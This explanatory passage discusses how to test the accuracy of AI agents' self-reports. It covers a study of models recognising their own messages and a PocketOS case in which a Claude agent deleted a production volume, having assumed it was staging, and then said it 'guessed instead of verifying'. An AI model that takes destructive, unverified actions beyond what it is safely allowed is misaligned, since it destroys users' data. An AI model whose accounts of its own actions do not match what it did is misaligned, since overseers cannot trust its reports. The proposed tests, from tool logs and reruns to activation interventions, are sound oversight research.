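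The ratios also differ between models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that only 7 of 25 models recognised their own messages. The newer Qwen3.8-27B did so clearly. When asked who had written a message, it gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others, a ratio of at least 11. But the paper also tested authorship, so this ratio can't be applied to reports about deliberation. To get a ratio for those reports, researchers would need to use interventions to establish whether the model deliberated in each of many runs, then ask the same neutral question after each one.

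### Testing "I guessed instead of verifying"

The PocketOS agent's statement that it "guessed instead of verifying" is easier to test than "I acted without thinking", because an agent can think at length and still guess. The agent claimed both that it did not check what it was deleting and that it instead assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

A user in Crane's position could settle the first claim from a complete list of tool calls. If the agent never looked up which environments used the volume, it did not verify. The user could also ask the question neutrally in copies of the conversation and give the log to another model. Agreement between their answers would be evidence that the agent's description is accurate, but not that the agent produced it by introspection. If the software hides the agent's reasoning, the user cannot even tell whether the agent deliberated in writing.

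An outside investigator with the saved context and access to the same version of Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild the task with an imitation of Railway's service. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 3 of 100 when the volume is labeled as used by production. That would support the claim that it had assumed the deletion was safe for production. If it still deletes the labeled volume in 58 runs, the assumption probably made little difference. The investigator could also replace the rule against guessing with "always verify". If the agent then stops using the word "guessed" but behaves the same way, the wording of its confession came from the rule. These tests don't require access to the model's activations, but they can't reveal exactly what the network computed before the original deletion.

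Anthropic, as the model's developer, could test the claim further if it had the saved text. If replacing "staging" with "production" in the activations largely stopped the deletions, the agent's statement "I didn't understand what I was doing" would be true only in the sense that it had a false belief about the volume. Anthropic could then change that belief in the earlier activations, leave the visible command unchanged and ask for the explanation again. If the agent still said that it had assumed the volume belonged to staging, its original confession could have been correct about the guess but have come entirely from reading the log.
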